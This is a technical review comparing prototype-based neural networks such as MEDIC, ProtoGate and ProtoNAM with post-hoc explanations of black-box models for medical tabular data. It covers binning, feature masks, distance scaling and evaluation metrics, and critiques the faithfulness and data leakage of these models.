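# Prototype-based neural networks for medical tabular data, compared with post-hoc explanation of black-box models

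## What a prototype model is, and how it differs from explaining a black box

A prototype-based neural network classifies a new case by comparing it with a small set of examples, called prototypes, that it learns from past data. In medicine, the case is usually a patient's record, and the network predicts a diagnosis or an outcome such as death. The network computes its prediction from this comparison, so a doctor who looks at the closest prototypes sees part of the calculation itself. It is more common to train a black-box model, which nobody can follow from input to output, and then run a second program to explain its predictions.

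### Why clinical tables are hard for neural networks

A clinical table has one row per patient or hospital encounter and one column per clinical variable. Patient records, laboratory systems and pharmacy databases store their core information this way, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026). A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic layers, and training adjusts the layers' weights until the outputs fit the known answers. Neural networks became the dominant method for analyzing images and text years ago, but they worked less well on tables.

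One reason is that medical tables are often small. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 public biomedical tables, 22 of them clinical, and half of the clinical ones have fewer than 1,000 rows. Eight of its nine gene-activity tables hold between 50 and 203 samples, each with thousands of measured genes. With so many more columns than rows, some genes will separate the sick from the healthy by chance, and a flexible network can easily fit them. Useless columns do harm in larger tables too. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) suggested that networks are more sensitive to uninformative features than tree-based models are, and *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026) gives this as part of the reason for networks' weaker record.

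The columns also hold different kinds of data. Every pixel of a greyscale image records brightness, whereas a patient's row combines age, sex, a diagnosis code and a creatinine level. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes much of the networks' difficulty to this mixture. The columns have no natural order either. Shuffling the pixels of an X-ray destroys the image, but moving the sodium column next to the age column changes nothing, so a network cannot look for patterns among neighbouring columns as it does among neighbouring pixels.

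Medical tables can also have missing values. In the heart-disease table that Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues included, 16% of the values are missing. A missing value may be informative, since doctors tend to order a test when they suspect something, and *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026) warns that missing values can be more common in one class than in another. The outcomes that matter most are also often rare. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) gives hospital-acquired infection and septic shock as examples, and notes that a model can be right about nearly everyone while missing the few patients in danger. A model trained at one hospital may also do worse at another, where patients, treatments and coding habits differ.

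Neural networks have caught up a good deal with tree-based models. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues compared 21 models on all 94 tables. The ten with the best average ranks included networks, tree-based models and models pretrained on many other tables, and showed no statistically significant differences from one another. Tree-based models can still do better on particular datasets. On eICU, an intensive-care database covering many hospitals, *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) found no neural or pretrained model that consistently beat XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

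### One patient, explained twice

XGBoost is a black-box model because its computation is too complex for a person to follow, even though each of its trees is simple. A post-hoc explanation of a prediction comes from a separate procedure applied after the model is trained. SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used post-hoc tools, produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. An inherently interpretable model needs no separate procedure, at least in principle, because its own computation is meant to be readable as the explanation.

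Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) observed that one can easily produce several conflicting explanations of the same classification that are all persuasive, even though none is correct. They built their network so that its explanations would be "loyal to what the network actually computes".

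In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) trained a prototype network called MEDIC on the records of 312 people with cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, of whom 125 died. MEDIC predicted that one patient would die. This patient had fluid in the abdomen, swelling, an enlarged liver, a bilirubin level of 0.8 mg/dL, and an albumin level of 2.27 g/dL, well under the usual lower limit of 3.5.

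An attribution tool would start from an average prediction and list how much each feature adds or subtracts. In an invented example, the average is 40% and the contributions are as follows: albumin +18 points, abdominal fluid +12, swelling +9, bilirubin −6, and everything else +5, giving a risk of 78%. The list shows the reader which measurements changed the prediction, but not whether the training data included a similar patient.

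MEDIC's explanation is a list of stored case fragments, each with a similarity score. The closest fragment scored 0.864 and consists of seven conditions.

| Condition in the closest prototype | This patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,152 days since registration | 1,217 | Yes |
| Drug use recorded | Recorded | Yes |
| Bilirubin from 0.79 to 3.43 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme) under 3,668 | 728 | Yes |
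| No enlarged liver | Enlarged | No |
| SGOT (a liver enzyme) from 80 to 144 | 71 | No |
| Triglycerides of 172 or more | 125 | No |

The patient meets four of the seven conditions. (The published list gives the alkaline phosphatase limit as 366, apparently an error for the 3,668 that the network learned.) The second-closest fragment, at 0.846, has four conditions, and the patient meets only one. Karolczak and Stefanowski list the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals behind the classification, but this patient's liver is enlarged.

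These scores are possible because MEDIC turns each fragment into a list of numbers and measures distances between the lists, rather than counting matching conditions. Two fragments can therefore be close together even when their readable conditions disagree. The published list also omits how much each fragment counts for or against a prediction of death. The comparison does produce the prediction, but the version shown to the doctor may reflect it only loosely, so a prototype model needs a test of faithfulness as much as SHAP does.

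### The four steps of a prototype model

Most prototype networks share the same skeleton.

1. Encode the record. The network turns the patient's row *x* into an embedding *z* = *f*(*x*), a list of numbers. The space of embeddings is the latent space, and its axes need not correspond to any clinical measurement.
2. Compare the embedding with the prototypes. For each prototype *p*ⱼ, which is a point in the same space, the network computes a distance, commonly the squared distance *d*ⱼ = ‖*z* − *p*ⱼ‖².
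3. Turn distances into similarities. One simple rule is *s*ⱼ = exp(−*d*ⱼ), which equals 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
4. Combine the similarities into a prediction. Each possible outcome gets a weighted sum of the similarities, and a standard function called softmax converts these sums into probabilities.

Suppose a network has two prototypes, one for death and one for survival, and a new patient's embedding lies at squared distance 1 from the first and 4 from the second. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.02. If each similarity has weight +1 for its own outcome and −0.5 for the other, death scores 0.36 and survival −0.17, and softmax gives a 63% probability of death. Anyone can redo steps two to four by hand. Most of the model's remaining opacity is in step one, where an ordinary neural network encodes the patient's data.

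Designers keep the encoding because comparing raw rows works poorly. Most columns in a wide medical table have little to do with the outcome, and they can outweigh the few that do. The k-nearest neighbours method, which skips the encoding and takes a vote among the most similar training rows, ranked 19th of the 21 models that Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues ran on every table.

The next three sections explain these steps, first the encoding, then similarity and prediction, and finally how the network learns its prototypes.

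### Whole patients and parts, built in or picked afterwards

A prototype can be a whole patient or a part of one. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025), which argues that medical models should be interpretable by design, gives an example that uses whole patients. A new patient resembles one earlier patient who died soon and another who survived for a moderate time, so the model predicts an intermediate risk. This is easy to understand when a record has ten columns, but with 500 the doctor has to work out which of the many similarities mattered.

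A prototypical part covers only a few features and their value ranges, as in the cirrhosis example. It is quicker to read than a whole patient case and shows more specifically which features were compared. But it leaves out the patient's other features, and a combination of three or four laboratory ranges is less familiar to a doctor than a case.

In all the networks described here, the prototypes are part of the model, and changing one can change the prediction. Other methods pick prototypes for a model that already exists. MMD-Critic, for example, selects representative rows, and also rows that the representatives fail to cover, to help people understand the model. The prediction would be the same without these prototypes, so they are post-hoc explanations and raise the same doubts about faithfulness as a list of attributions. The two kinds of prototype look identical on a screen, so a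 buyer of clinical software would have to ask the vendor which kind is being shown.

### From learning vector quantization to MEDIC

Prototype models are older than deep learning. Teuvo Kohonen introduced one type, learning vector quantization, in the late 1980s. *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) reports 665 journal articles on it by November 2013. Each prototype has a class label and usually has the same features as the data, so on a medical table it can be read as a row of clinical values. The model gives a new case the label of the nearest prototype. In one popular early variant, training moves the nearest prototype of the correct class towards a training case and the nearest prototype of a wrong class away from it. Later versions derived such moves from an explicit cost function, and some also learned how much weight to give each feature in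 the distance.

Li and colleagues moved the comparison into a latent space that the network learns. They added a decoder, a second network that turns an embedding back into an input, so that people could see the prototypes. On handwritten digits, their network used 15 prototypes and classified 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. However, handwritten digits are an easy test, and the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs.

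That failure is one reason *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) does not use a decoder. Its network, ProtoPNet, compares patches of an image with stored patches, so a bird's head can count as evidence for a clay-colored sparrow because it looks like a sparrow's head from the training photographs. A step called projection replaces each learned prototype with the nearest training patch of the same class, so people can look at the prototype as part of a real image.

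Tables have no image patches, so models for tabular data define prototypes in other ways. *ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2023) uses training patients as prototypes. It selects a few features for each patient before comparing them with the prototypes, then predicts by a vote among the nearest ones. It was designed for very wide tables, with 62 to 197 samples and 2,000 to 5,966 features. In *ProtoNAM* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2024), a prototype is a representative value of a single feature, such as an age. The model adds up one curve per feature and doesn't compare patients with each other. MEDIC is the closest to ProtoPNet, with learned groups of laboratory ranges in place of image patches.

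There are still few part-based networks for tabular data. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) describe the existing ones, including their own MEDIC, as preliminary attempts.

### How researchers score the predictions

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 who are well. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Because the condition is rare, about 70% of flagged patients are well even though sensitivity and specificity are high.

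In this example, the model's accuracy is 89.5%, but a model that never flagged anyone would reach 95%. Studies of rare outcomes therefore often report the g-mean, the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. The g-mean is √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85, for the model above and zero for the model that flags nobody.

All of these figures depend on the risk level at which the model raises an alarm, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it. If two ill patients have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three well patients have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

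A model should be tested on patients it was not trained on, but a small table has few to set aside. Five-fold cross-validation therefore uses every patient for both training and testing, in different rounds. With 100 patients, for example, researchers make five groups of 20, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. They then average the five results. With very few patients, the average is still unreliable. The smallest table that Jiang and colleagues used has 62 samples, so each test group holds 12 or 13, and a single changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

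## Turning a patient record into parts that can be compared

ProtoPNet can compare patches of a photograph because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, but neighbouring columns of a medical table have no such connection.

Any group of columns could therefore be a part. The cirrhosis patient in the previous section had 15 features, which can form 32,767 groups, and a table of 2,000 genes has far too many groups to list. A model for tables has to learn which features belong together. It also needs a rule for deciding whether two values, such as albumin levels of 3.6 and 3.8, count as alike.

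MEDIC learns one set of feature groups and uses it for every patient. ProtoGate selects different features for each patient, and ProtoNAM treats every feature separately.

### How MEDIC puts a laboratory value into a bin

MEDIC replaces each laboratory value with one of three ranges, or bins. Karolczak and Stefanowski chose this design because doctors often speak of ranges rather than exact values. The network learns where each range begins and ends.

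Strict ranges are hard to learn because training relies on calculating how a small change in each of the network's numbers would alter its error. If a border between two ranges moves slightly, usually no patient crosses it and the error stays the same. When a patient does cross it, the error jumps. In neither case can the training procedure calculate which way to move the border.

MEDIC therefore starts with fuzzy bins. Each bin *k* has a centre μₖ, and a value *x* belongs partly to every bin. Its membership in bin *k* is

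*b*ₖ(*x*) = exp(−*d*ₖ) / (Σⱼ exp(−*d*ⱼ) + ε), where *d*ₖ = (*x* − μₖ)² / 2σ².

The top of the fraction is a Gaussian, or bell curve, that peaks at the bin's centre. Dividing by the sum makes the memberships add up to 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly membership falls with distance. Training adjusts σ and the centres along with the rest of the network.

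Suppose the albumin bins have centres at 3.65, 3.75 and 3.89 g/dL and the bandwidth is 0.1. (These numbers are illustrative. The centres are chosen to give the borders that MEDIC learned.) A patient with an albumin of 3.72 has these memberships:

| Bin | Centre | *d* | exp(−*d*) | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 0.245 | 0.783 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.045 | 0.956 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 1.445 | 0.236 | 0.12 |

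These memberships change smoothly as a centre moves, so gradient descent can adjust the centres during training. With a bandwidth of 0.02, the patient's membership in bin 2 would be 0.99, and the fuzzy bins would behave almost like strict ones.

Later in training, MEDIC switches to hard bins and fixes the borders. Each value now goes entirely to the bin with the nearest centre, so the border between two bins is the midpoint between their centres. Here the borders are (3.65 + 3.75)/2 = 3.70 and (3.75 + 3.89)/2 = 3.82. The lowest bin has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. An albumin of 3.72 becomes (0, 1, 0), a one-hot vector, meaning that exactly one entry is 1.

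The result is easy to read but discards a lot of information. Albumin levels of 2.27 and 3.69 both become (1, 0, 0), although the first is far more worrying, while 3.69 and 3.71 get different vectors. The vectors also do not show that bin 2 lies between bins 1 and 3, because all three are equally far apart.

### Do the learned cut-offs match clinical ones?

Karolczak and Stefanowski conclude that MEDIC's cut-offs "closely align with clinically recognized reference ranges". Their examples are albumin, prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot) and triglycerides, which they compare with ranges from the American College of Clinical Pharmacy (ACCP). The table below compares all ten numeric features from the cirrhosis data with the adult ranges in ACCP's *Reference Values for Common Laboratory Tests*.

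| Feature | Learned cut-offs | Reference range | Where the cut-offs fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin (g/dL) | 3.70 and 3.82 | 3.5–5 | Slightly above the lower limit |
| Triglycerides (mg/dL) | 137 and 172 | Under 150 | On either side of the limit |
| Prothrombin time (seconds) | 10.52 and 10.93 | 10–13 | Both inside the range |
| Platelets (thousands per mm³) | 271 and 291 | 150–350 | Both inside the range |
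| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 0.79 and 3.43 | 0.3–1.2 | One inside, one at 2.9 times the upper limit |
| Cholesterol (mg/dL) | 345 and 668 | Under 200 | 1.7 and 3.3 times the limit |
| SGOT, now usually called AST | 80 and 144 | 10–30 | 2.7 and 4.8 times the upper limit |
| Alkaline phosphatase | 3,668 and 4,113 | 30–120 | 31 and 34 times the upper limit |
| Urine copper (µg/day) | −8.98 and 103.76 | Not listed | One is impossible |
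| Days since registration | 2,152 and 2,343 | None | Not a laboratory test |

MEDIC's cut-offs for albumin and triglycerides are close to the clinical ones. Prothrombin time is a weaker match. Its lower cut-off is half a second from the bottom of the normal range, but doctors treating liver disease worry about slow clotting, which lengthens prothrombin time, and MEDIC has no cut-off near 13 seconds. It also has no platelet cut-off near 150, where a low count begins.

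MEDIC's cut-offs for the other laboratory tests are further from clinical reference values. NBME's *Laboratory Reference Values* (2024), from the organization behind the US medical licensing exams, lists cholesterol above 240 as high, but MEDIC's first cut-off is 345. For alkaline phosphatase, a barely raised level of 130 and an extreme one of 3,600 fall in the same bin. Modern ranges may not fit these results exactly, because laboratory methods differ and the patients joined the study between 1974 and 1984, but this seems unlikely to explain a roughly thirtyfold gap within one bin.

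Reference ranges help separate healthy people from sick ones, but everyone in this table has cirrhosis, so it makes sense for some of the cut-offs to differ. A bilirubin cut-off of 3.43 may separate mild from severe disease better than one of 1.2. But a doctor can't check an unfamiliar cut-off like this against the usual ranges, which was part of the appeal of binning.

The number of days since registration is a more serious problem. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Cirrhosis Patient Survival Prediction* (2023) defines it as the time from registration to death, a transplant or the end of the study, whichever came first. For a patient who died, it is the survival time, which nobody could know when making a prediction. The repository does not list it as a feature, but MEDIC uses it as one. It appears in five of the 14 prototypical parts that Karolczak and Stefanowski published for this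 dataset.

The copper cut-off of −8.98 leaves the lowest bin empty because copper excretion cannot be negative. Karolczak and Stefanowski reasonably interpret this as the network disabling an unnecessary bin. The two remaining bins are divided at about 104 µg a day.

They also suggest that the narrow middle bin for albumin, from 3.70 to 3.82 g/dL, may mean that small changes there are critical. But ordinary laboratory variation is about as large as the bin's width of 0.12 g/dL. In *Comparative evaluation of methods to determine intra‐individual reference ranges*, repeated albumin measurements on control serum had a standard deviation of 0.12 g/dL. Albumin also varies naturally within a person. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* puts this variation at 3.20% and the measurement variation at 2.65%, and calculates that two results must differ by 11.52%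 for a laboratory to be 95% confident that the change is real. At this albumin level, that is about 0.43 g/dL, more than three times the width of the bin.

If a patient's true average is 3.76, the middle of the bin, and the variation follows a bell curve with those percentages, only about 30% of the patient's test results would land in the bin. The rest would fall in the bins on either side, so MEDIC's description of a stable patient could change from one week to the next. The network may have needed only one albumin cut-off, around 3.75, which would make the middle bin unnecessary.

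### How masks pick out parts

After binning, MEDIC joins all the one-hot vectors into one list of zeros and ones, *b*. The ten numeric features supply 30 entries, and categorical features such as an enlarged liver supply the rest. MEDIC then applies several masks to *b*, each with one weight per entry. Multiplying a mask *m* by *b* entry by entry gives a part, *m* ⊙ *b*, which leaves out any entry whose weight is zero. A small network turns each part into an embedding, which MEDIC compares with its prototypes.

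Without further pressure, every mask might keep nearly every entry. MEDIC therefore adds a penalty to its training error:

λ × (average of |*M*ᵢⱼ| over all masks and entries),

where *M*ᵢⱼ is the weight that mask *i* gives to entry *j*. This is an ℓ1 penalty, meaning that it uses absolute values. A penalty on squared weights would almost stop pushing as a weight approached zero, but the ℓ1 penalty keeps pushing just as hard, so many weights reach zero. Later, MEDIC rounds the weights to 0 or 1 by applying a threshold, and each entry is either in the part or out of it.

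The strength λ controls how long the parts are. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend starting at about 1 and lowering it until each part has a manageable number of features, ideally fewer than five to seven. The 14 published parts have between three and nine conditions. The shortest requires bilirubin from 0.79 to 3.43, no enlarged liver and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin.

Some features group together. Nine parts include the spider-shaped vessels, and the other five all combine alkaline phosphatase, SGOT, triglycerides and days since registration. More surprisingly, no part includes fluid in the abdomen, swelling, an albumin below 3.70 or a bilirubin of 3.43 or more. Swelling, albumin and bilirubin are three of the five variables in an established risk score for this disease, along with age and prothrombin time, according to OpenML, a public repository of datasets.

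The patient in the previous section had swelling, abdominal fluid and very low albumin, but none of the published parts describes any of these. Low albumin could still affect the prediction, because it makes the patient a worse match for parts that require a higher level. A doctor would have to infer this effect from the mismatch.

### How ProtoGate selects features for each patient

MEDIC applies the same masks to every patient. In a table with thousands of genes, different genes may matter for different patients, even those with the same disease. Jiang and colleagues therefore designed ProtoGate to produce a separate mask for each patient. They first rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training patients.

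1. Screen the features for everyone. A gating network reads the patient's row *x*. An ℓ1 penalty pushes many weights in its first layer, *W*, to zero, and a gene whose weights are all zero no longer influences the mask.
2. Choose features for this patient. The remaining layers produce a number μ_d for every gene *d*, and the mask value is *s*_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + ε_d)). During training, ε_d is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Afterwards it is zero. ProtoGate selects every gene with a positive mask value.
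3. Apply the mask. ProtoGate multiplies the patient's row by the mask, entry by entry, to get *x* ⊙ *s*.
4. Compare and vote. ProtoGate finds the *K* training patients whose masked rows are closest and predicts the most common class among them.

The noise in step two makes it possible to penalize the number of selected genes. A count jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives training no slope to follow. With noise, each gene has a probability of being selected, and that probability changes smoothly. If μ_d is 0.5, the probability is 84%, and if μ_d is −0.5, it is 16%. The full penalty is

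λ_global × ‖*W*‖₁ + λ_local × Σ_d P(*s*_d > 0),

where ‖*W*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute first-layer weights.

The screening in step one is "soft" because step two can bring back a gene that step one dropped. In the gating network, one gene can determine whether another is selected. The share of selected genes that step one had dropped was 3% on a table of two-year survival and 89% on a toxicity table.

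Sorting patients by distance also produces sudden jumps. During training, ProtoGate replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation that gives each stored patient a probability of being the nearest, the second nearest and so on. The training error is *K* minus the expected number of neighbours in the correct class. If *K* is 3 and two neighbours are expected to have the right class, the error is 1. This smoothing matters a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues trained with ordinary sorting, balanced accuracy on a lung-cancer table fell from 93.6% to 59.5%. (Balanced accuracy is the average share of correct predictions across the classes.)

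ProtoGate kept between 76 and 469 genes per patient on average, out of thousands, which is still far more than a doctor could read through. The masks also affect distances. Because the average of each gene is 0, setting a gene to 0 makes it look average. If ProtoGate selects a gene for one patient and drops it for another, the comparison treats the second patient's level as average, whatever it really was.

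### Co-adaptation, and what the tests found

When one network chooses features and another predicts from them, the chosen features can look like an explanation but reveal little about why the prediction was right. In a case that Jiang and colleagues cite, a model called L2X identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy even though its predictor received only a single pixel. One pixel cannot show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but the network that chose the pixel had access to the whole image, so it could encode the answer in the pixel's position, and the predictor could learn the code. This is an extreme example of co-adaptation, in which a trainable predictor learns to score well on poorly chosen features.

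ProtoGate's predictor is a nearest-neighbour vote with no trainable parameters, so it can't learn to infer the class from which features were selected. The gating network has to choose features that bring patients of the same class together. Jiang and colleagues argue that this eliminates co-adaptation, but the gating network might still select one set of genes for patients who look ill and another for patients who look well. Masked rows with different patterns of zeros would then tend to separate by class, even if the genes had little to do with the disease. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

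Jiang and colleagues tested feature selection on artificial data, where the correct features are known. Each dataset had 200 samples and 100 features, and only a few features determined the class. In one dataset, which features mattered depended on whether feature 11 was negative. The researchers scored the selections with F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the right features and adds few wrong ones. For example, a model that selects 16 features, including three of the five right ones, has an F1 of 0.29.

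ProtoGate's F1 score for feature selection was 0.29 on two of the three datasets, the highest of ten methods. On one of these two, LSPIN had a higher balanced accuracy for prediction than ProtoGate (59.0% against 58.7%), but its F1 for feature selection was 0.15. Co-adaptation would produce this pattern. ProtoGate never ranked higher for prediction than for feature selection on any of the three datasets.

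These results are encouraging but weak. An F1 of 0.29 means even the best selections were mostly wrong or incomplete, and no method reached 61% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Rankings among models that perform this poorly are little evidence of how they would perform on easier data.

On the third dataset, which Jiang and colleagues designed to break the assumption that similar patients belong to the same class, ProtoGate's F1 fell to 0.17. In part of the data, the class depended on the size of a feature but not its sign, so samples with values of −2 and +2 could belong to the same class despite being far apart. In medicine, for example, potassium is dangerous when it is too low or too high, but a distance-based model would place those two groups of patients at opposite ends. This is less of a problem for MEDIC's bins, because low and high values are no further apart than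 low and middle ones.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether ProtoGate's selections helped other models. Applying ProtoGate's masks to the data raised the average normalized score of an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier from 35 to 79. This shows that the masked data are useful, but it does not rule out signalling, because the new classifier also receives the pattern of zeros.

Jiang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time on seven biomedical tables. Without the per-patient penalty, balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 22 percentage points and the model kept between 846 and 2,601 genes, so the per-patient selection clearly matters. The benefit of the global screening is less certain, because removing the global penalty lowered balanced accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. On every table, that drop was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated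 runs.

Replacing the nearest-neighbour vote with a trainable predictor also lowered accuracy on all seven tables. On the lung-cancer table it fell from 93.6% to 70.0% with a small neural network, but on the prostate table the drop was about one point. The number of neighbours also affected accuracy. On the colon-cancer table, the smallest of the seven, accuracy was 84.0% with three neighbours and 75.3% with four.

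### ProtoNAM's prototypes of single values

ProtoNAM is an additive model, so its prediction is a sum of separate contributions from the features:

prediction = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Xiong and colleagues gave each feature its own prototypes, or representative values, because ordinary neural networks tend to learn smooth curves, while the real effect of a feature may jump at certain values. Each prototype μⱼ has its own straight line, *a*ⱼ*x* + *b*ⱼ. ProtoNAM blends the lines according to how close *x* is to each prototype:

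*A*(*x*) = Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ*x* + *b*ⱼ)ρⱼ / Σⱼ ρⱼ, where ρⱼ = exp(−(*x* − μⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The function ρⱼ is a radial-basis function, which means that it depends only on distance. It is the same bell curve that MEDIC uses for its fuzzy bins. But MEDIC learns its bandwidth and later switches to hard bins in one step, whereas ProtoNAM shrinks σ on a fixed schedule:

σ = 1 / (1 + exp((*T* − *T*ₘₐₓ/2) / τ)).

Here *T* is the current training step, *T*ₘₐₓ is the last one, and τ is 16. The bandwidth σ starts near 1 and ends near 0, with most of the change in the middle of training. In a run of 1,000 steps, it falls from 0.88 to 0.12 between steps 468 and 532.

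In an invented example, a feature has prototypes at 0.3 and 0.7, and their lines give 1 and 3 for a patient whose value is 0.45. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the prototypes get weights of 62% and 38%, and the result is 1.76. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the nearer prototype gets almost all the weight and the result is 1.00. By the end of training, only the nearest prototype's line applies to each value, so the curve can jump at the midpoint between two prototypes.

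The blended value then passes through a small network with up to four layers. Each layer adds a correction to the output of the earlier ones. Training penalizes the error of every partial sum, so the early layers learn the main trend and the later ones fill in details.

Users can plot each feature's contribution to ProtoNAM's prediction as a curve, which shows how the prediction changes over the feature's whole range in more detail than MEDIC's three bins can. On MIMIC-II, an intensive-care database, ProtoNAM's predictions of death varied most with age, and the curves for age, bilirubin and potassium had many small jumps. Some jumps may reflect real thresholds and others may be noise. Xiong and colleagues leave expert evaluation of the explanations to future work. They also note that ProtoNAM may miss irregular patterns where data are sparse, as they often are in medicine for the extreme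 values of the sickest patients.

The trade-off is that ProtoNAM does not compare patients with one another. Because it uses a separate curve for each feature, it also cannot show that low albumin matters more when bilirubin is high. An extended version adds curves for pairs of features, shown as coloured maps. A further version allows every combination of features, but Xiong and colleagues describe it as uninterpretable.

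The prototypes also seem to contribute less than the model's name suggests. On a house-price dataset, removing them raised the error only from 0.553 to 0.555, while removing the layer-by-layer corrections raised it to 0.568. On MIMIC-III, a larger intensive-care database, the best settings used one prototype per feature. With one prototype, ρ cancels out of the formula and *A*(*x*) is a straight line. So the model Xiong and colleagues tested on that database was an additive network whose prototypes had no effect on locating values.

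### Categories and missing values

MEDIC gives every category its own entry of 0 or 1. In the cirrhosis table, the drug column records whether a patient received D-penicillamine or a placebo in a clinical trial, so the "drug" condition in some of MEDIC's parts refers to one arm of that trial. ProtoNAM can number the categories instead, because its prototypes can isolate each number and give it its own line. Many other networks would treat category 3 as more than category 2, though that order may be meaningless. ProtoGate's biomedical tables contain gene measurements, and its rescaling step is designed for numbers like these.

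Missing values are harder to handle because MEDIC's binning formula requires a number, and Karolczak and Stefanowski give no rule for what to do without one. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes filling the gaps in the cirrhosis table with the column average. If Karolczak and Stefanowski used data prepared this way, a patient who never had a triglyceride test would still get a triglyceride bin, and a doctor reading the explanation could not tell that the result had been filled in. In ProtoGate, a gap filled with the training average would become 0 after rescaling, so a missing value, an average value and an unselected gene would all look the same.

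Filling the gaps also removes any information they carry. OpenML describes a related version of the cirrhosis data that includes follow-up visits. Patients often made extra visits because they were getting worse, and doctors did not always order the full set of tests at those visits. MEDIC could keep this warning sign by giving each laboratory test a fourth bin for "not measured".

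## Measuring similarity between patients and turning it into a prediction

Once a patient's record is in numerical form, a prototype model needs a way to measure how far the patient is from each prototype, and a way to turn those distances into a prediction. The simplest distance uses the original features. For a patient *x* and a prototype *w*, it is

*d*(*x*, *w*) = (*x*₁ − *w*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *w*₂)² + …

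This is the squared Euclidean distance. Each feature adds its own term, so anyone can see where the distance comes from.

### Putting different measurements on one scale

The distance given by the raw formula depends on the units. If two patients differ by 50 in platelets (thousands per mm³) and by 1.5 in albumin (g/dL), the squared differences are 2,500 and 2.25, so platelets account for more than 99.9% of the squared distance. But 1.5 g/dL is the full width of the normal range for albumin, and 50 is at most a quarter of the normal range for platelets.

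The usual remedy is to rescale every feature first. One can divide by the standard deviation (which gives z-scores), by the range from lowest to highest, or by the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the values. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated features of different shapes and measured the average difference between two random cases after each kind of scaling. With 500 cases, they found:

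| Shape of the feature | Standard deviation | Range | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Uniform | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two peaks | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A skewed feature has many low values and a few very high ones, as bilirubin often does. Range scaling gives such a feature much less influence than the others, because a single extreme result widens the range and leaves the other patients' scaled values close together. Interquartile scaling has the opposite effect and gives the skewed feature more influence. Z-scores weight features the most evenly of the three, since the average squared difference between two patients is 2 whatever the feature's distribution. When the feature is skewed, though, a few patients with extreme values account for much of that average.

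Categorical features such as sex need a different rule because their values can't be subtracted. Gower's distance, a popular choice since 1971, divides each numeric difference by the feature's range, counts each category as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and averages the results. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) points out that this gives categorical features more weight, because they always score the minimum or the maximum. Two random patients differ by an average of 0.5 in a category that splits the group in half, but by only 0.19 in a laboratory value with a bell-shaped distribution.

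Van de Velden and colleagues correct this by dividing each feature's distance by its average over all pairs of patients, so that every feature has the same average influence. Equal influence is a reasonable starting point for exploring data, but a classifier shouldn't necessarily give sex as much influence as creatinine.

### Why distances lose contrast in wide tables

As the number of features grows, the distances between patients become more similar relative to their average. For independent, normally distributed z-scores, the squared distance between two random patients has a mean of 2*p* and a standard deviation of √(8*p*), where *p* is the number of features. With 10 features, that is 20 ± 8.9, so the standard deviation is 45% of the mean. With 2,000 features, it is 4,000 ± 126, or 3% of the mean. The nearest patient is then barely nearer than a typical one, and *High-Dimensional Concentration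 and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) notes that small errors in the data can change which patient is nearest.

Real columns are rarely independent, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that dependence slows this loss of contrast. Low contrast is also not always harmful. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) derived an approximate formula for the probability that the nearest neighbour in noisy data is still the truly similar case. This probability depends on how much real difference the columns contain relative to the noise.

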